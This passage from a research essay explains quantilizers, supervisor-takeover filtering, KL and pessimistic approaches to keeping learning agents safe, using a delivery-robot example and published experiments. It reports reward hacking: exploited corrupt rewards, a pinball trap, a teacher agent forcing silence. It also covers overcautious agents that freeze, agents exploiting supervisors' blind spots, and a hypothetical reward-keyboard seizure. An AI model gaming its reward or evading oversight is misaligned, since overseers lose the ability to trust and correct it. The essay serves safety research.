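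No other method can offer the same guarantee and a higher score. An agent that picked some action *a* with probability above γ(*a*)/*q* would exceed the limit if all the harm came from that action. Every agent with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability at or below this cap. The highest-scoring way to do so is the quantilizer's, which gives the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

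*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a simulated grid. One, two or four tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, while a corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Agents that quantilized observed about the same reward but obtained a much higher true reward, though with more variation. An agent that chose evenly among the corrupt tile and four good ones would average a true reward of 0.72. With only one good tile, it would average 0.45.

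### Dropping what supervisors would have stopped

A quantilizer can use takeovers as its score. Suppose the robot draws a complete plan for each delivery, including how it will respond to traffic, from its prior policy, which is the policy it had before any training on takeovers. Supervisors would stop a share *p* of these plans. Now suppose the robot discards any plan they would have stopped and draws another, with nothing else changed.

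The plans that remain made up a share 1 − *p* of the total, so each is now 1/(1 − *p*) times as likely as before. This matches Taylor's definition exactly, with the prior policy as the base distribution, a score of 1 for plans that supervisors would leave alone and 0 for plans they would stop, and *q* = 1 − *p*. So no kind of harm can increase by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), including harm that supervisors cannot see.

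If supervisors stop 20% of plans, the factor is 1.25. Suppose 8 out of 1,000 plans do some harm that never shows up on camera, a rate of 0.8%. Supervisors stop 200 plans. If none of the 8 is among them, the rate among the remaining 800 is 8 in 800, or 1%. If supervisors stop 2 of the 8 for some other reason, the rate is 6 in 800, or 0.75%.

This is a deduction from Taylor's definition, not an experimental result, and it could go wrong in several places. For example, it assumes that supervisors always treat a plan the same way, but they might stop it on some days and not on others, depending on their mood or on whether a van comes. Suppose they stop plan *a* with probability *s*(*a*), and the robot discards it with the same probability. The plan's new probability is the old one multiplied by (1 − *s*(*a*))/(1 − *p*), so it is never more than 1/(1 − *p*) times the old one. The limit still holds,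 although the robot is no longer strictly a quantilizer.

The limit of 1.25 also depends on the robot discarding whole plans. A robot that is already in the road cannot go back and draw a different delivery, so it may have to discard and redraw single actions as it goes. If supervisors would stop 20% of its actions at each of 10 steps, only about 11% of runs (0.8¹⁰) get through without a redraw, and the limit rises to about 9.3.

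The robot has to predict what supervisors would stop, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it discards 30% of plans when supervisors would have stopped only 20%, the limit rises to 1.43. If it misses a plan that supervisors would have stopped, the harm from that plan remains. But the limit depends only on the share of plans the robot discards, so even a bad filter can't make hidden harm much more common unless it discards a large share.

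A more nervous supervisor can make the robot do harm more often. Suppose that out of 10,000 plans, 8 do harm that supervisors would notice and 2 do hidden harm. A calm supervisor stops 2,000 plans, including the 8. The remaining 8,000 contain 2 harmful plans, or 2.5 per 10,000. A nervous supervisor stops 6,000, also including the 8. If the 4,000 extra plans stopped are all harmless, the rate rises to 2 in 4,000, or 5 per 10,000. The robot then does harm twice as often per delivery, because it repeats the surviving plans more. If the supervisor picks the extra plans at random, this removes about one of the two harmful plans, and the rate stays at about 2.5 per 10,000.

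Extra caution therefore makes each delivery safer only if it removes harmful plans more often than chance would. The same is true of takeovers as a whole. If they remove a share *r* of all the harm, they multiply the harm per delivery by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*), which is below 1 only when *r* is larger than *p*.

### A robot that minimises takeovers has no such limit

Suppose the prior policy uses a certain alley once in 100,000 deliveries. The robot loses its camera connection there, so supervisors have never stopped it, and it hurts someone on 1 in 10 trips through the alley. Under the prior policy, that is one injury per million deliveries. On ordinary streets, supervisors take over needlessly in 1% of deliveries, so a robot trained to minimize takeovers scores best in the alley. If it always goes that way, it injures someone in 1 delivery out of 10, which is 100,000 times as often as before.

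The filtering robot also keeps using the alley, but at most 1.25 times in 100,000 deliveries if it discards 20% of its plans. It protects people from the alley by keeping the original proportions among the plans nobody objects to.

Few of the usual training methods preserve those proportions. RLIF penalizes takeovers but doesn't limit how far the robot may move from its prior policy. Retraining the robot to imitate its own uninterrupted runs comes closer to preserving them. If the robot also imitates the supervisor's recoveries, it learns actions that the prior policy may never have taken, so we can't judge their harm by comparing them with that policy. Designers could use the robot and supervisor together as the base distribution, since people have at least seen how the two behave together.

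### Being close on average is not enough

Developers often keep a language model near its starting point by adding a penalty for distance to the training objective. Marklund and colleagues analyse a version that maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(*P* ‖ *P*₀),

where *P* is the new distribution over policies, *P*₀ is the starting distribution, and λ sets how hard the agent pushes on the proxy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new agent makes each choice, and average over the choices the new agent makes.

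They prove what they call Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information about what people want, however small, there is a proxy that carries no more than that amount, and a λ, with which the agent does better than the starting distribution. The theorem requires that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others. It doesn't provide a way to find λ or guarantee that a given company's proxy is one that works.

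Because KL is an average, a moderate value can hide an enormous change in the probability of one action. Suppose an agent used to take an action once in a billion times, now takes it 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before. The action has become 100 million times likelier, but the agent's KL divergence from its old behaviour is about 1.75 in natural logarithms. A quantilizer with *q* of about 0.17 has the same divergence but never makes any action more than 6 times likelier. If the action does hidden harm, the quantilizer gives much better protection, even though the two agents are equally close to accepted behaviour as measured by KL.

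A bounded proxy score can limit how much more likely training makes any choice. If the score runs from 0 to 1 and training finds the exact optimum of the formula above, the limit is a factor of e^λ. This is about 7 when λ = 2, which compares well with a quantilizer, but about 485 million when λ = 20, which is too large to be of practical value.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared measures of closeness in five environments. The χ² divergence penalises very large increases in likelihood much more heavily than KL does, and it was often better at preventing reward hacking (scoring well on the proxy without doing what people want). Limiting how far the agent changed the situations it ended up in worked consistently better than limiting how far it changed its individual actions. A robot could make only small changes to its steering, for example, and still end up on a completely different street.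 In a task that involved patients' glucose levels, the researchers therefore kept those levels near what they were under the base policy.

### When the unstated effects can also be good

Taylor's bound covers only harms, but the score may also omit benefits that designers care about. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward *U* and an unknown implicit reward *I*, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that *I* averages at least −*k* in human demonstrations. The reasoning is that people may forget to write a requirement down, but they mostly follow it when they do the task themselves.

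Which strategy gives the best guarantee depends on how good or bad *I* can get. If it can be terrible but never better than some limit *c*, a quantilizer is best. Its true value is at least

average *U* of the quantilizer − *k*/*q* − (1 − *q*)*c*/*q*.

With no hidden benefits, *c* is 0 and the possible loss is *k*/*q*. In the route example, *k* is half a minute, so with *q* = 0.25 the loss is at most 2 minutes, as in the table.

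If the hidden harm has a limit *c* but the hidden benefits have no limit, maximising guarantees the highest available *U* minus *c*, and copying people guarantees their average *U* minus *k*. One of these always beats anything in between, so quantilizing is no longer the best choice. If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only copying the demonstrations exactly guarantees anything.

This last result is consistent with Taylor's bound, which holds however bad the harms are. A good average can conceal large harms that large benefits cancel out. For example, once in 10,000 runs a robot might stop to call for help for someone who has collapsed, which is worth 100,000 minutes. Equally often, it might cause an accident that counts as a loss of 100,000 minutes. The average is zero, so the robot's behaviour seems harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks the fastest tenth of runs, which excludes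 every run in which the robot stops to help. If the accidents all happen in those fast runs, they become ten times as frequent, and the robot loses an average of 100 minutes per run. Expected harm has risen tenfold, as Taylor's bound allows, but the benefits that used to offset it have disappeared.

So designers who want to rely on the bound need to know the base distribution's harm rate, not just that its outcomes are good on balance. Estimating that rate is fairly realistic for a delivery robot, since accidents leave records and unplanned rescues are rare. It would be much harder for an agent whose work could lead to either a cure or a pathogen.

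Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In the first, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right, so the agent that maximised the reward parked on the wrong side of a hill. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop but was rewarded for leaning forward, and it fell over. In the third, an agent playing pinball learned to trap the ball between two bumpers and score points indefinitely. Carey trained the quantilizers on the best-scoring recordings of people doing the same tasks.

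The quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings only on the hopping task with *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, so the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help. Carey notes that the quantilizers only approximated the ideal because they learned from a limited number of recordings. For example, the best 1% of the 3,835 hopping runs is only about 38 runs. In these tests, most of the protection came from staying close to human behaviour, and selecting the better recordings mostly added little or made the results worse.

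### Unsafe starting points and small gains

All of this depends on the base distribution already being safe. If 1 in 50 of the trusted behaviours does serious harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 only guarantees that the probability of serious harm is at most 2, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. A new robot's prior policy may well be that bad, since people supervise it because they don't trust it yet.

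Designers can filter plans first and then quantilize. If supervisors remove 20% of plans and the robot picks from the fastest 10% of the rest, hidden harm increases by a factor of at most 1.25 × 10 = 12.5. Filtering has already removed most of the visible harm, so the factor applies to a smaller starting amount of harm. This doesn't help if the prior policy already does a lot of hidden harm, and neither does any other method that relies on the same supervisors.

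The designers could also use a model trained to imitate careful people as the base distribution, although in unfamiliar situations it may behave in ways those people never would. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a language model trained on human writing and asked to continue a plan by "a good person". The model might instead write as someone who merely thinks they are good. Stronger selection is more likely to turn up something stranger, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and kindly biologist.

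Jermyn's main objection is that quantilizing adds little to just using the model. An easy way to build a quantilizer is to draw about 1/*q* samples and keep the best one. An output can be chosen only if it is drawn, so drawing *n* samples makes no output more than *n* times likelier, the same limit as with *q* = 1/*n*. But a thousand samples take a thousand times as much computation as one and provide only about 10 bits of selection, equivalent to 10 yes-or-no choices. The selection that makes the agent more capable also moves it away from the behaviour people trust. A developer who wants more capability might do better to train a larger model.

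One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from human behaviour, not safer than the generative model. They make sense when the base distribution is safe and the task requires little selection. The reader added that developers might avoid the computation that sampling requires by training a new model on the selected outputs. The reader thought the more important weakness was that the training data may not be safe.

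Filtering by takeovers fits that description of a good use quite well. If supervisors stop 20% of plans, the robot draws an average of 1.25 plans for each one it carries out, which is about a third of a bit of selection. The gain in ability is just as modest, because filtering can make any plan, brilliant or dangerous, at most 1.25 times as likely. If the prior policy finds a clever solution once in a million attempts, the filtered policy will find it at most 1.25 times in a million. Designers who want a much better robot have to accept a smaller *q* or improve the starting policy some other way. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

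### Small steps away from normal can add up

MIRI also notes Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose three robots each use a fire lane on 1 delivery in 10. A fire engine can get past one or two robots, but not three. If the robots choose independently, they block the lane 1 time in 1,000.

Now each robot becomes a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1, and the fire lane is the fastest route. Every robot uses it every time, so the lane is always blocked. The harm has increased 1,000-fold, although no robot has made any of its own choices more than 10 times as likely. The same happens when one robot makes many choices in a row. Even with *q* = 0.9, which hardly selects, the harm can increase by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 separate choices.

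The remedy is to apply *q* once, to the whole plan for all three robots. The lane is then blocked at most 1 time in 100. But complete plans are much harder to generate and compare than single actions, and the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length.

Separate choices are less of a problem if harms add up. Suppose each robot in the fire lane scratches a parked car with some fixed probability, whatever the other robots do. Ten times as many trips through the lane then means at most ten times as many scratches, and the original limit holds. But the designers can rely on this only if they know that hidden harms don't depend on combinations of actions, which is hard to know about harms nobody has identified.

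### Mild does not mean timid

A quantilizer limits how unusual the agent's behaviour can become, but it doesn't favour doing nothing. If careful human drivers cross a junction as soon as the light turns green, a robot that copies them will cross too, because waiting would be unusual. Mild optimization could even involve drastic action, such as emergency braking, in situations where that is normal. A pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst still-plausible explanation of the world, may instead prefer to stay at the depot.

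The limit also applies to cautious actions such as waiting or turning back. Suppose the prior policy turns back at a difficult crossing in 5% of its plans. If the robot filters out the 20% of plans that supervisors would stop, it can turn back in at most 6.25% of those that remain. With a nervous supervisor who stops 90% of plans, the figure could reach 50%. A robot that only minimises takeovers could turn back every time.

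So a robot can inherit a great deal of caution through filtering only if its supervisors stop a large share of what it does, and the limit on hidden harm is then loose. If filtering removes 90% of plans, hidden harm per delivery could be ten times what it was. The robot could avoid this increase by staying at the depot whenever a plan is discarded, instead of drawing another. Its total harm could not rise, as long as staying at the depot is harmless, but it would deliver only one parcel in ten.

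## Is a supervisor's caution the same as well-founded pessimism?

A robot may stay at the depot because its supervisors stopped most of its plans, or because it can't rule out that leaving would end in disaster. An onlooker couldn't tell which. But researchers have proved safety guarantees for agents whose caution comes from their own uncertainty, and no such proofs exist for agents that inherit caution from nervous supervisors. Inherited caution would be easier to defend if it worked similarly to caution based on uncertainty.

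### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that starts with a huge collection of world-models. Each model is a complete hypothesis about the agent's surroundings. From the history so far and the next action, the model assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe and what reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict badly lose weight to models that predict well.

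At each step the agent ranks the models by weight and goes down the list until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β, which the designers choose. These are the models it still treats as plausible. For each plan π, it calculates the average discounted reward *V*(π, ν) in every plausible model ν and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest:

max over π of [ min over plausible ν of *V*(π, ν) ].

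Suppose the delivery robot can take a familiar street or a new underpass, and only three models have any weight left.

| World-model | Weight | Value of street | Value of underpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The underpass is clear | 90% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The underpass is crowded | 7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The underpass often floods, which would ruin the robot | 3% | 0.7 | 0 |

An agent that maximised its average reward would value the underpass at about 0.87 and take it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would take it too, because the top two models cover 97% of the weight and the worse of them gives the underpass a reward of 0.8. With β = 0.98, the agent also has to include the model in which the underpass floods, so it takes the street.

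An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also keeps weighted models of the mentor's behaviour. At each step it randomly draws one world-model and one mentor-model, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore decides when to hand over control, unlike in a takeover, where the supervisor decides.

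### What the two theorems guarantee

With probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of handing over to the mentor falls to zero. This performance result assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. There is no bound on how long this takes.

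The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns a half. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that guarantees of this type do not count earlier disasters against the agent. The theorem compares the agent's performance with what the mentor would achieve from the agent's current position. A robot that has driven into a canal therefore meets the standard if it does as well as the mentor would from the bottom of the canal.

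Protection from the canal has to come from the safety result. Let *E* be some kind of event that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a canal. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the weight the agent initially gives to the true world-model. To explain *c*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until *E* happens, and then predicts zero reward for ever. The number *c* is the twin's initial weight divided by the true model's.

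As long as *E* has never happened, no observation can favour the true model over its twin, so the ratio between their weights stays at *c*. If β is high enough, the twin is always among the plausible models, and any plan that would cause *E* at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or hands over to the mentor. The designers needn't describe *E* or even think of it. But the agent's collection of models must contain the twin. Cohen and Hutter therefore include every model that a computer could run within certain limits of time and memory, and a program must be able to check for *E* within related limits.

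The required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs β = 0.9999999. A long period under the mentor's control could raise the true model's weight to, say, 0.5, and β = 0.99995 would then be enough.

Nobody can run this agent as it stands, because it would have to update an infinite collection of hypotheses on its whole history and then search all possible plans for the one with the best worst case. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is manageable only for a very simple class of models. Such a class may well not include the true world or the twins, and then the proofs would not apply.

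### Whose blind spots does the caution follow?

Suppose a parked truck blocks the supervisor's video view but not the robot's radar. In 5 crossings out of 100, a car is coming behind the truck. The supervisor can't tell which 5, so they stop the robot all 100 times. They are right to do so, because the risk is 1 in 20 and the break-even threshold is 1 in 1,000. But if the robot learns to wait at parked trucks, 95 of every 100 waits will be at roads its own radar shows to be clear. A pessimistic robot with good reason to trust its radar would wait only in the 5 crossings where a car is coming.

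In the reverse case, the supervisor can see the cars through an overhead camera, while the truck blocks the robot's sensors. The supervisor takes over 5 times and lets the robot cross 95 times, and all 100 crossings look the same to the robot. If the robot copies only the supervisor's braking, it learns to stop at every truck. Penalizing takeovers has the same effect, as long as the supervisor never objects to waiting. But a robot that treats the absence of a takeover as approval has 95 examples in favour of crossing and 5 against. If it learns to cross and the supervisor later leaves, it will pull out in front of a car 1 time in 20. A pessimistic robot would wait or hand over control because, given what it knows, there could plausibly be a car behind the truck.

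A robot that inherits its supervisor's caution can therefore be too cautious when it sees well and lack caution when it sees badly. The inherited caution matches pessimism only to the extent that the supervisor and the robot are ignorant of the same things.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can't reproduce an expert's behaviour everywhere, often because robots and people perceive differently. Such a learner is bound to make some mistakes, and it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. The researchers prove that it helps to practise in situations reached by good policies the learner can carry out. For the robot behind the truck, that might mean learning a route with clearer views, even if the supervisor would never need one.

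A supervisor whose view is blocked by a truck knows it, but many gaps in what people can see are less obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They tested the code and looked at its results, but not in the way needed to reveal silent defects, which cause no visible failure. An agent trained on oversight like this would inherit little caution about silent defects, because its supervisors felt no need for any.

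### Caution that outlives its reasons

In the underpass example, suppose the flood model predicts a flood on half of all trips, while the other two models predict none. The mentor takes the robot through once and the underpass is dry. The flood model's weight falls from 3% to about 1.5%. The other two models now cover more than 98% of the weight, so a robot with β = 0.98 starts using the underpass. The robot becomes bolder only where it has evidence, and it stays just as cautious about canals because no mentor has driven into one.

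Takeovers are evidence about a particular supervisor watching a particular version of the robot. Suppose an early version misjudged vans at 1 crossing in 50, and supervisors stopped it 500 times. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1 in 10,000, well below the break-even threshold. A method that keeps all earlier labels, as DAgger does, still trains on those 500 examples of stopping for vans.

The caution can also block the evidence that would correct it. A robot that always waits for vans never shows that it can now judge them properly, so it can't find out whether its supervisor would still object. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where penalties early in training discourage exploration, so the agent learns from a narrow range of situations and stays conservative. As the researchers tightened the limit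 on safety costs, the agents failed less but became more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 the agent learned not to move at all.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) similarly argues that if the takeover trigger is too conservative, the robot acts on its own too rarely to learn much about the limits of its competence.

Collecting new takeovers helps only if the supervisors have changed their minds. According to *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a review of research on joint decision-making, people's distrust of a machine arises regardless of how well it performs, and each mistake they notice makes them reject more of its later decisions. Some supervisors do relax, as the experienced Claude Code users did when they stopped approving each action by hand. But nothing ensures that people relax at the same rate as the agent improves.

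It isn't always safe for caution to fade, either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. The rate of requests can safely fall toward zero if the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. Inherited caution that doesn't fade might therefore be useful in situations where experience transfers badly, though a supervisor's past takeovers would match those situations only by luck.

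### Dangers that nobody has met

Suppose the supervisors all work in a city where the canals never freeze, so the training data contain no takeovers on ice. If the company then sends the robot somewhere colder, its training doesn't determine whether the robot will avoid the ice because it looks like water or use it because it looks like a wide, empty road. With a probability that depends on β, Cohen and Hutter's agent would not go onto the ice before its mentor did.

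*OSIL* (2026) has this limitation too. It learns safe behaviour from examples of what people don't want, so if the examples leave out an important kind of bad behaviour, the agent may not learn to avoid it.

Even when the training data contain a lesson, agents may not carry it over to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares agents that imitated a safe teacher with agents that imitated a teacher who did the same tasks while ignoring safety. The comparison covered a simple mathematical control problem, a simulated quadcopter and a language-model agent doing customer-management work. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but agents with the safe teacher had considerably more trouble on new tasks. Caution seems to transfer worse than the rest of the teacher's behaviour, which is worrying if designers rely on it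 in unfamiliar settings.

Watching a robot is also different from controlling it. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it when in control. For example, a person steering the robot would take the footbridge without a thought, but if they were watching it roll down a slipway towards the ice, they might assume it was turning round.

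### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

The guarantees for staying close to accepted behaviour, such as the quantilizer bound, assume that designers have access to that behaviour itself. In practice they often have only a neural network trained to imitate it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to an imitation may give little protection.

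Suppose a careful driver never uses the tram tracks. The imitator wasn't trained on this junction, so it assigns the tracks a probability of 1% instead of ruling them out. If the robot takes the tracks every time, its KL divergence from the imitator is only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but its divergence from the driver is infinite. Training ensures that the imitator assigns a fair probability to whatever the driver does, but not that it assigns almost none to what the driver would never do.

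Their main theorem uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis about how a person behaves, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event *E*, and predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward afterwards. If *E* has never happened, no amount of data can distinguish the two. The second hypothesis has less weight only because its program is longer. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and an agent that follows it diverges from the imitator by at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, over its whole lifetime. After a simple unprecedented event, the agent can therefore get close to the maximum reward while its measured divergence from the imitator stays small.

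This argument is almost the same as the one using the twin in the 2020 proof. In that proof, a hypothesis that no data can refute keeps the agent away from new events because the agent plans for the worst, whereas a similar hypothesis here allows the agent to do something terrible after a new event. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

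To see whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral supplied the student's replies and served as the imitation of human conversation. A second model scored how positive each reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

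With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the nats it used were at the start, because once a conversation has gone silent, Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence every time, but it used almost its whole budget trying. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent and 89% with the 20-nat agent.

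Ten nats correspond to behaviour that the imitation would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep silent while a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably further from real human behaviour than from the imitation of it. The experiment confirms that training can amplify simple behaviour that people would not show. However, the result was rude rather than catastrophic, and the theory requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, which was not why the silence was simple.

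Waiting at the kerb is about as simple a behaviour as staying silent. A robot that stays close to an imitation of cautious drivers, who sometimes wait, might therefore wait forever if its reward favours that. Its designers could easily mistake this for caution it learned from the drivers.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the driver and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give these probabilities at the junction:

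| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Use the road | 38% | 29% | 50% | 29% |
| Use the tram tracks | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 21% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 79%, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 21% of the time. If the driver's true policy is among the plausible models, the imitator is never more likely than the driver to take any given action, so an agent close to this imitator is at least as close to the driver. The chance of asking eventually falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They had no practical way to build such an imitator, and were reluctant to recommend a handful of neural networks as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

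### Attempts to make pessimism practical

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the 2020 agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It maximises its average reward as usual, but hands over to a mentor whenever the predicted value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −*L* for ever is enough to trigger a handover. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn what mentors can do.

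Unlike the 2020 result, theirs gives a rate for how often the agent falls clearly short of its best mentor. Over *T* steps, the number of such steps grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3), which is roughly 10,000 in a million if the constants are ignored. If *L* is large enough, the agent is never the first to trigger a given simple event, though each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required *L*. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every catastrophe. The agent is still not computable. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it would avoid a success that no mentor could achieve.

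*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that is related to pessimism and can actually be run. It draws an output from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others might also have produced it. If two of three models are assumed safe, an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one model and 1 in a million under the other two has about a 0.3% chance of being accepted. After *R* rejections the method gives no answer. Its risk is at most *R* times the average risk of the safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

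The drawback is that the method often abstains, because the outputs of even harmless language models often overlap very little. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can make the method much weaker, and proposes a version that identifies and excludes those models. Three robots trained by the same supervisors would have a more basic problem, since they may well agree on the same mistake.

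Another option is to train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), language models trained on an ordinary learned reward did much worse without a KL penalty, while those trained on a pessimistic reward did better without one, even though they moved a long way from their starting point. This is encouraging, but it guarantees nothing about events that have never happened.

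### What supervisors know that the reward leaves out

The best argument for supervisors is that all these agents judge a plan by its reward. Suppose the robot's plan is to park on a dropped kerb, where it would block a wheelchair. The first time, this may be an unprecedented event, so Cohen and Hutter's agent would leave it to the mentor. But if the mentor parks there once without noticing the wheelchair, the reward stays the same, because the designers never included wheelchairs in it. This refutes the twin that predicted zero reward. The agent has correctly learned that blocking the kerb doesn't reduce its reward, so its pessimism no longer prevents it from doing so every day. A supervisor who sees the wheelchair will press the stop button every time.

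*OSIL* relies on this kind of knowledge. People can often collect examples of unwanted behaviour even when nobody can accurately specify how bad it is, although the examples also carry the biases of whoever chose them. A pessimistic agent can't get this knowledge by being more careful about what it is uncertain of, because it is confidently optimising an incomplete score.

Designers could try to combine the two by letting takeovers lower the reward of a pessimistic agent. The agent might then have two plausible models. In one, its reward depends on whether the supervisor objects, and in the other, on whether the supervisor would object if they could see everything. Both fit the data from junctions with good cameras. At the junction behind the hedge, their predictions differ, and a pessimistic agent would act on the worse one and keep away.

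Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about an agent that could seize the keyboard on which people type its reward. They call the argument informal and ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it. The hedge example shows one reason for their caution. If a mentor once takes the robot through that junction and something goes wrong out of sight without a penalty, the second model loses weight and the agent has evidence that harm behind the hedge goes unpenalised.

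## How much harm has this caution prevented, and what has it cost?

Proofs show what caution can do if their assumptions hold. Measuring how much harm it prevents in practice requires letting agents act and counting what goes wrong. The clearest evidence of this kind in favour of takeovers dates from 2017 and comes from video games.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train agents by trial and error without letting them ever make certain mistakes. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the barriers that shelter the agent in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

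For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. The team then paused the game and used the recorded decisions to train a neural network called the Blocker to predict which actions the researcher would block. The Blocker took over from the researcher, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

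The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. The researchers most wanted to avoid letting a catastrophe through, so their method starts with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and then raises it until the agent can learn the game. A Blocker set this way is more cautious than the human it imitates, because it also blocks actions the human would probably have allowed.

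In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 5,000 per million frames to 100.

The false alarms did no visible harm to performance. Blocked agents seemed to improve faster than agents that were penalized for catastrophes but could still cause them. However, isolating the effect of false alarms would require a comparison with a Blocker that never made any. Saunders and colleagues had also picked catastrophes that a player can avoid by changing course at the last moment. In Space Invaders, a player can shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The researchers saw no sign that their agent used this strategy, so forbidding it didn't lower the agent's score, but a more skilful agent might have lost points.

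### The agent did not become reliably cautious

The Blocker stayed on permanently. In Pong, it was still needed after the agent had mastered the game, because the agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 games. The probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 30% at different points in training.

Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties there, and further training on the rest of the game can make it forget what it learned. When they switched learning off, attempts fell to about 3 in 1,000 games. When they also made the agent always take its most likely action, there were no attempts. Agents that received penalties without being blocked had to cause a catastrophe now and then to relearn how bad it was, even though the penalty in Pong was larger than anything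 they could gain from the game.

So the experiment supports using a filter that inherits a supervisor's caution and keeps running. It gives much weaker support for relying on the agent itself to be cautious. A delivery robot that has learned to wait for vans could lose the habit in the same way while its engineers train it to climb kerbs.

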